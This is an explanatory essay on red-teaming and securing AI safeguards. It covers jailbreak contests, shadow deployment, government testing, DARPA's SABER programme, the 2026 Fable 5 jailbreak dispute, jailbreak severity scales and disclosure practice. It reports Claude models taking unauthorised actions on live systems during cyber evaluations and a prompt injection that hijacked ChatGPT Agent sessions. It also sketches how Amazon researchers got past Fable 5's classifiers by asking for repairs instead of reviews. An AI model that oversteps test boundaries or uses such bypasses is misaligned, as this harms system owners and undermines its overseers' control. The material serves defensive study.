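Prizes influence which attacks people look for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. It rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and the first success against each target, which encourages people to collect easy wins quickly. In the contest that accompanied the study of 12 published defences, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one, which encourages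 people to refine their attacks. Anthropic's bounty pays most for a technique that works on everything, which is closest to what a person planning a weapon would need.

Nasr and colleagues' contest was stricter than their automated tests because an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task. This rule is realistic, since a user who gets what they asked for has less reason to suspect that anything else happened.

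### Running the safeguard in the shadows

Contests provide almost no evidence of how a safeguard treats ordinary users, because hardly anyone enters one to make ordinary requests, such as asking for help with homework. Shadow deployment provides this evidence by running the new safeguard on live traffic while only the existing one's decisions take effect. The team then reads a sample of the exchanges on which the two disagree and adjusts the threshold before the new safeguard affects users.

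Anthropic ran its final system in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used in 2025, would have contained only two or three refusals, far too few to measure the rate reliably. A month of live traffic removes nearly all of that sampling error, but not the effect of the season. Many students are on holiday in late December, so the rate may be higher in term time, when more of them ask about chemistry.

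The figures for Anthropic's earlier systems come from their first week of actual use, so they aren't quite comparable to figures from a shadow deployment. In actual use, someone who is refused often rewords the question and may trigger a second refusal, whereas in a shadow deployment the same user would get an answer and move on.

Shadow deployment is a poor way to measure missed attacks. In the earlier example of a service with ten million exchanges a day, 5,000 flags caught 900 of 1,000 attacks. The other 100 are among the 9,995,000 exchanges that nobody flagged. A reviewer who read those at random would find about one attack in every 100,000. At five minutes per exchange, finding one would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a safeguard that never blocks them, so a good result in shadow deployment may not last once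 the safeguard goes live.

### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models and safeguards before companies release them. Companies have mostly given the two bodies access voluntarily, and that access can go well beyond what a paying customer gets.

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of its work with both bodies. It had given them versions of Claude with different levels of protection, including none, together with its classifiers' scores and documents on how the safeguards worked together. Each kind of access saves the testers time. For example, they can use the unprotected model to tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguards or from the model's lack of knowledge, and the scores to see how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Anthropic said that one universal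 jailbreak from this work led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that technique would not have stopped related ones.

OpenAI described similar work in the same month. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Combined with a prompt injection, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it repaired them within one business day. The case is a good argument for testers with mixed skills, because OpenAI's engineers had at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, and the attack worked only when CAISI combined conventional hacking with an attack on the model. The British institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

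The public learns about such tests mainly from the companies, which prefer to write about flaws they have already repaired. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks both institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the system, but it gives counts only for the bounty, not for their work. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could serve as a manual for attackers. But the number of testers, hours and successful attacks would reveal little of use to an attacker, and publishing it would let outsiders compare one release with the next.

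### SABER and the whole machine

Defenders can test a real chatbot product on a screen, but the software that steers a military vehicle is harder to test because an attacker may target the vehicle's cameras, its radio link or the ground in front of it. DARPA set up its SABER programme to find out what such attacks can do.

DARPA's *SABER* claims that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The claim is wrong about AI in general, because criminals fooled a Chinese tax office's face recognition system while it was in daily use. It may well be right about military vehicles and drones, although an army that had carried out such an attack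 would be unlikely to announce it.

The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, gave the plan to prospective bidders in March 2025. According to Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, nobody had combined four kinds of attack that an enemy would be free to combine:

- physical attacks, such as decoys, camouflage and printed patterns
- adversarial attacks on the AI model
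- cyberattacks on the computers and data around it
- electronic warfare, such as interference with sensors and radio links.

The combination matters because one attack can make another more effective. If interference cuts a drone off from its operator, the drone has to rely on its own vision software, and nobody can correct that software's mistakes. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

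SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors supply attack techniques and build them into a common toolkit. A government team uses the toolkit in the field and writes down the tactics that work. The "blue teams" bring vehicles and drones that already exist. The plan covers 24 months:

1. Four months of preparation.
2. A nine-month exercise against a self-driving ground vehicle, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine.
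3. A second nine-month exercise on the same pattern, against a drone with rotors.
4. Two months to write up the tactics and estimate the risks.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least seven days. The red team will work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none, so the exercises may show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. The programme covers small models that recognise objects and terrain, not large language models.

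Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C).

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's average speed, so P = 0.5, with T = 0.4 and C = 0.3. If P has a weight of 0.5 and T and C have weights of 0.25 each, R = 1 / 0.425, or about 2.35. DARPA requires R to rise 20% above the first experiment's value by the third, and hopes for 40% by the fourth.

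The red team could meet that requirement without slowing the vehicle any further. Repeating the same attack with T = 0.2 and C = 0.1 raises R by 31%, to 3.08. A cheaper attack is a real danger to an army because more enemies can afford it, but readers of the final scores will need P separately to know whether the attacks became more damaging.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the combined techniques can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. A rise in R over nine months doesn't establish this, because any team will probably improve as it gets to know one vehicle. For comparison, DARPA would need a second team that practises for just as long without those techniques.

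The contracts came about a year after the plan. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026. The same magazine's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin that month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

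If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the first two experiments would fall before October 2026. Kitware's later start suggests the schedule may have moved. No exercise results appear to be public yet, and many may never be, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve every publication.

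SABER also does not include fixing the weaknesses it finds. DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the people who run the vehicles. As with GARD, the most likely product is a set of testing tools.

### When a test reaches real systems

The most realistic way to test whether a model can break into computers is to give it real hacking tools and remove its safeguards, because testers want to know what it could do if someone bypassed them. The main protection is then the isolation of the test environment, which failed several times in 2026.

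On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. OpenAI had its own incident that month, when agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

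On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A correct configuration would not have prevented this incident, because the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and relied on it to stay within its task.

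Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and its own for a shorter time. The outside tests had resumed by 31 August, Reuters said. Anthropic also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pausing the evaluations was sensible, but it meant that for those weeks the company learned less about the models it was preparing to release.

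A small error rate isn't good enough when a company runs many evaluations. Suppose it runs 10,000, one in 200 has a faulty network setting, and in one in ten of those the model attacks a system outside the test environment. That makes five incidents. If an independent check before each run catches nine in ten faulty settings, the expected number falls to 0.5. The check has to be separate because if the same engineer writes both it and the setting, one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

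Anthropic said it would change how it contains and monitors its tests and set new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had already reviewed OpenAI's incident. These measures are reasonable, but Anthropic describes them too generally for another laboratory to copy them.

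Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release had given no warning that the problem was so severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour. One is a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. The testers deliberately set it up so that no permitted move leads to the answer. The model should report that the task can't be done rather than look for the answer outside the permitted boundary.

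This trap is useful because it reproduces the conditions of a real accident without letting one happen. Like any fixed test, it will probably become less useful over time, as later models learn from published descriptions of it or developers train against it. Testers will need new traps, run in isolated environments that contain the model's actions even when it fails.

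## Grading and repairing a jailbreak found after release

Testing before release always misses some jailbreaks. When someone reports one, the company must quickly judge how dangerous it is, because the possible responses range from a small update to withdrawing the product. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline for nearly three weeks.

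### From report to repair

Most of the steps appear in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) or in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a Washington think tank. In order, they are:

1. Reproduce the report. The team runs the reported prompts several times on the live product and tries variations, since the reporter may have been lucky or may have found one example of a wider weakness.
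2. Compare the result with what weaker tools can do. If older models or ordinary software do the same task equally well, the jailbreak gives an attacker very little.
3. Grade the jailbreak, so that the most dangerous reports get the fastest response.
4. Mitigate. A temporary rule, a banned account or a disabled feature can limit the damage while the team works on a proper repair.
5. Retrain the classifier on examples of the technique, along with harmless requests that resemble it.
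6. Test for new false positives by running the retrained classifier on ordinary traffic.
7. Release the new version and watch how it behaves.
8. Tell those affected. They include the reporter, users whose requests the classifier now blocks, and sometimes a government or other companies with the same weakness.

The company also needs records of past conversations to find out whether anyone used the jailbreak before the report arrived. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, although customers disliked the rule.

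### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber work.

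Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past those classifiers and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning.

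On 12 June officials called Anthropic and, according to a source at the company, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

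The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story.

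### What Amazon had found

Both sides accept that Amazon got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that would help an attacker.

Anthropic says that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

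Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned its answers into test scripts by hand, in several steps. She considers this ordinary defensive work.

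Administration officials described something much more serious, claiming in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details.

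Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question. It named the models it tested, and Moussouris, an outside expert who read the report, agreed that the work was routine. The officials published nothing to support their claim about Mythos's full abilities. But Moussouris didn't publish a comparison of her own, and few outsiders have seen Amazon's report. Outsiders can't settle the argument about who refused what, because the accounts come from Sacks and anonymous sources.

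The order is also poor evidence of how dangerous the government thought the jailbreak was, because officials had other worries. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China might gain access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

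A different finding, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), may have deserved more attention. Within hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. Over two more days, they extended it to some tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the institute as describing "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had completed one, but harder to reconcile with the company's statement, three days later, that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it was benign or minor.

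### The safety margin

Anthropic's reason for calling Amazon's finding minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and every harmful request scores at least 70 when stated plainly. If the company blocks everything from 70 upwards, a disguise that takes 20 points off a harmful request scoring 80 gets it through at 60. If the company blocks from 40 upwards, leaving a 30-point margin, the classifier still catches that request. The same disguise would get a request scoring 50 past the classifier, but that request was harmless anyway. A disguise that takes off 45 points would still get the harmful request through. The margin also blocks every request from honest users that scores between 40 and 70.

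Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would annoy people. It sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach beyond the boundary:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request through that the classifier should have blocked, but the request lies in the safety margin or, in some cases, in the ambiguous area beyond it.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing.
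- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful things.

Anthropic has published a list that classes ransomware and sabotage of power stations as prohibited uses. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) is "high-risk dual use", where dual use means work that helps both defenders and attackers. Finding flaws that other models can already find is "low-risk dual use", and debugging is benign. Fable 5 should block prohibited uses, high-risk dual use and some low-risk dual use.

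Most of what Amazon reported fits the third category. The one exploit demonstration fits less well, because the list classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic can still argue that the demonstration was harmless because other models could produce it. Moussouris's description also suggests an innocent purpose, since a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the flaw to show that it is gone.

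### What the repair achieved and cost

Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless but trained a new classifier to block it, and worked with the government on the change. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

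The 99% applies to one technique, and a new one could succeed much more often. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials. Even with no failures, a tester needs about 300 trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attackers can also keep trying. At a 1% success rate, they would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, unless the company notices and closes the account.

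The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic admits without giving a figure. Suppose a service receives a million harmless debugging requests a day, and the share it flags rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. Another 3,000 requests a day would then go to the weaker model. If ten people a day were trying the reported technique, the repair would divert about 300 harmless requests for each attempt it stopped. While Fable 5 was still offline, Moussouris had argued that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

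Anthropic is the only source for the 99% figure, the report of extra false positives and the comparison with weaker models. The company also says that testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no test results. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms that the government was satisfied, but not how well the classifier performed.

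Withdrawing the model caused much more disruption than the new classifier. The SiliconANGLE article reports a British MP's complaint that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. A company could prepare for such an emergency by keeping a cautious version ready that sends every cyber request to a weaker model, and switch to it while investigating. It is unclear whether that would have satisfied the administration in June, since its order covered all uses of the model by foreigners.

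### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no common definition of a serious jailbreak. Security teams rate ordinary software flaws with a common standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal for jailbreaks as modelled on it. Anthropic is developing the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and still calls it an early draft.

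The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). The grader first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker tools do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
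| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

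The capability gain axis, which concerns expertise in hacking, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of skilled prompting and produces work that would impress a professional hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The grader adds the four scores and reads off a level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so a company shouldn't treat three low findings as equal to one high one. Adding scores suits such a scale, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them. If each extra point tripled the danger, two extra points would make it nine times as great. (Anthropic doesn't give a multiplier.)

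The level from the sum is a floor. Graders may raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The company has no quick way to mitigate the jailbreak, because it exploits something fundamental in the model.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with others that are still open.

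For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start temporary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

A floor makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower grade after scoring. But a score of zero for capability gain sets the grade at CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is.

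Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable, and its grade would have been high enough to require a response. Using a jailbreak to find the same flaw today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it. The grade therefore drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

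By the same rule, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If the administration was right about Mythos's full abilities, capability gain and breadth would both be high. The scale couldn't have settled the dispute by itself, but it would have focused the dispute on whether weaker models could do the same work, which both sides could test.

### A score for reach across models

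0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a different formula. It gives much of its weight to how many companies' models a technique defeats. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* defines the score as

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and counts as zero if the technique can't move between subjects. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. BV has more weight than BM because a technique that defeats several companies' safeguards is harder to explain by one company's mistake.

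Suppose a pupil finds a phrasing that makes tutoring chatbots hand over finished homework. It works on the chatbots of 2 vendors out of 5, on 6 models out of 20, and in 3 school subjects out of 4, and the answers average 90% for quality. The score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.045 + 0.225 + 0.27) = 6.4.

Suppose another technique works on only one of the 20 models and one subject, but produces a perfect plan for shutting down a power station. Its score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.0075 + 0 + 0.3), or about 3.6, and the homework trick scores nearly twice that.

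This comparison is a little unfair to 0DIN because its standard tests don't include homework. Four of the five concern dangerous drugs or weapons. The fifth measures how much of the opening of a Harry Potter book a model will reproduce, and counts as one subject in RT like the others. The formula has no term for how much harm a subject could do, or for what an attacker could achieve without the jailbreak. The formula is useful for deciding whom to warn, because a technique that works on four vendors' models needs four repairs. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model would learn more from the CJS scale.

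CNAS proposes four axes of its own, which overlap with both systems.

| What the grader considers | Anthropic's draft | 0DIN | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger beyond what existing tools allow | Capability gain | Not scored | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Retargetability | Universality |
| Number of vendors and models affected | Not scored | Two separate shares | Not scored |
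| How easily other people can get the technique | Discoverability | Not scored | Diffusion |
| Whether it works over long conversations and tool use | Not scored separately | Not scored | Depth |

A measure of depth would have helped describe the British institute's result, which first covered single answers and later some multi-step tasks. An attack on a real network usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is less useful to the attacker.

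### Who decides what counts as new

The most important judgement on Anthropic's scale is the choice of baseline, meaning the tools the grader compares the jailbroken model with. A grader who checks only whether a weaker model can also find a flaw may understate how much the jailbreak helps an attacker. Suppose each reported flaw takes half an hour to check. If one in 50 of the weaker model's reports is real, an attacker needs about 25 hours of checking to get one real flaw. If one in two of the jailbroken model's reports is real, he needs about an hour.

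Anthropic's draft lowers the capability gain assigned to a technique that produces many false leads. The grader should apply the same standard to the tools in the baseline. In its account of its June test, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the other models needed, how many false reports they produced, or whether the testers pointed them to the right file.

The baseline also changes whenever somebody releases a new model. If a company published an unguarded model as capable as Mythos, a jailbreak of Fable 5 might drop to CJS-0 even though the world had become more dangerous. The lower grade would correctly measure what the jailbreak adds, but the scale doesn't measure the total danger, which a government needs to know when deciding how urgently hospitals should update their software.

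A company that grades a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to choose a low severity grade. Anthropic had filed papers for a stock-market listing when the order came, and it would have lost customers in a long withdrawal. But a company has the logs, the unguarded model and the people who built the classifier, so it can usually produce an initial grade sooner than anyone else.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, test variations across many models and coordinate the response. This would clearly improve on telephone calls and a 90-minute deadline. But the agencies might not be neutral either, if the NSA was already seeking controls before Fable 5's release. A company could grade the jailbreak first and an outside body could then repeat the comparison, with both publishing their scores on each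 axis. Readers could then see whether the two disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing, which would make such a check possible.

### Would the scale work for biology?

Anthropic designed its scale for cyber jailbreaks, and several parts would be hard to apply to biology. A tester can run a weaker model's exploit against a flawed program and see within minutes whether it works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon that way, so the score for capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion.

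A biology scale would also need a different rule for breadth. A cyber technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth, which is reasonable because the owner can repair the flaw. In biology, a group that already has a laboratory and most of the necessary knowledge may need help with only one step, so a very narrow jailbreak could be enough. Skill at prompting would count for less, since the group would still have to do months of practical work after getting the answer. The scale should probably score how much of that work the model makes easier.

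Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains how the company later narrowed the block, a repair in the opposite direction to the one in June. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden subjects, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the list, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

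The update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology should see fewer of them. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research in biology.

Anthropic doesn't publish a matching figure for missed attacks. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 fallbacks before the update came from people with harmful aims. An 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks, which could include all 20 of those or only 3. The company's check makes the first outcome more likely, but "generally" is vague for a safeguard against biological weapons.

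### The cyber rules loosen

Anthropic changed its cyber safeguards again with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests still go to a weaker model.

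Most of what Amazon made Fable 5 do in June is therefore now a permitted use of its successor. This fits Anthropic's original claim that the behaviour was useful to defenders and carried little risk. Competing models had also improved since June, which lowers the capability gain, and customers had complained about the blocks. Anthropic doesn't say how much each factor influenced the decision.

Anthropic reports that its own tests, two outside organisations and automated testing by Gray Swan found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. This leaves open how many lower-severity jailbreaks they found. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to people who need the blocked abilities, through programmes that vet security professionals and life scientists.

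Eligible business customers can now use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. Under a system due to start in the autumn, they will store the records themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects their privacy, but Anthropic will depend on them to find out whether anyone has already used a newly reported jailbreak.

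## Passing on knowledge of attacks

Anthropic could fix Fable 5 in June 2026 because researchers at Amazon had told it about a bypass. Amazon had no trouble reaching the right people, but a student who finds a jailbreak may not know whom to tell. Even if she reaches the right company, the company's fix protects only its own users, and the same technique will often work on a competitor's model.

The most detailed kinds of information in an attack report help defenders most, but they also do the most damage if they leak.

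| What is shared | What the recipient can do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Repeat the attack and confirm that it works | A leak gives attackers a working tool |
| The general pattern | Write new examples and look for variations | The description is too vague to reproduce |
| Who is attacking | Close the same person's accounts | An innocent customer loses privacy or access |
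| The repair | Copy a rule or a design | It doesn't suit another model, or attackers learn how to avoid it |
| Training examples | Retrain a classifier quickly | Some examples contain dangerous answers |

### From researchers to companies

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both authors have long experience looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at the non-profit MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for AI companies and governments. The table lists the reporting routes they described in August 2026.

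| Company and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement with no end date |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | No payment and no secrecy agreement; the finder agrees a publication date with Anthropic and may warn other companies |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement with no end date |
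| Google | Feedback button and a form for illegal content | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | None, because its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | None |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. We can't tell from one case how the company treats most reports, but this one was unusually serious.

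*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's rewards programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, and that people who report forbidden content have to go elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives. The feedback button let them mark a single answer as unsafe but not describe the technique behind it, and they got no acknowledgement.

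Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. This argument has some merit, since an engineer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, whereas repairing a jailbreak usually means retraining and retesting a model or a classifier. The number of reports could also be a problem. If each took half an hour to check, the 8,648 successful attacks from Gray Swan's two-week contest would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

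Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic also repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, although the repair dealt with only one technique. The volume of reports is a good reason for Google to limit a programme to universal jailbreaks and other dangerous ones, but someone who has found a way to get weapons recipes out of a model needs a better way to report it than a feedback button.

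### Secrecy, legal risk and grading

Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from discussing any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither agreement clearly allows a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

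Secrecy makes sense until a flaw is fixed. Suppose a fix takes 30 days, and each day there is a 2% chance that a malicious person discovers the technique independently. If the finder keeps quiet, the chance that this happens before the fix is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). If she posts the technique on social media, malicious people will almost certainly have it at once.

Security researchers traditionally shared knowledge of attacks through coordinated disclosure. The finder waited a fixed period, usually a few months, before publishing, while the company worked on a fix. During that time, the finder could still tell other affected companies privately.

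A safe publication date is harder to choose for a jailbreak. A repaired classifier may still miss variations of the attack, and other companies may not have repaired their models. Nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A recipe for a poison also remains dangerous after a chatbot stops giving it out.

These are good reasons to keep prompts and dangerous answers secret for a long time, but they don't justify hiding how many universal jailbreaks a company received last year or how long it took to repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar distinction. They would let agreements keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected companies.

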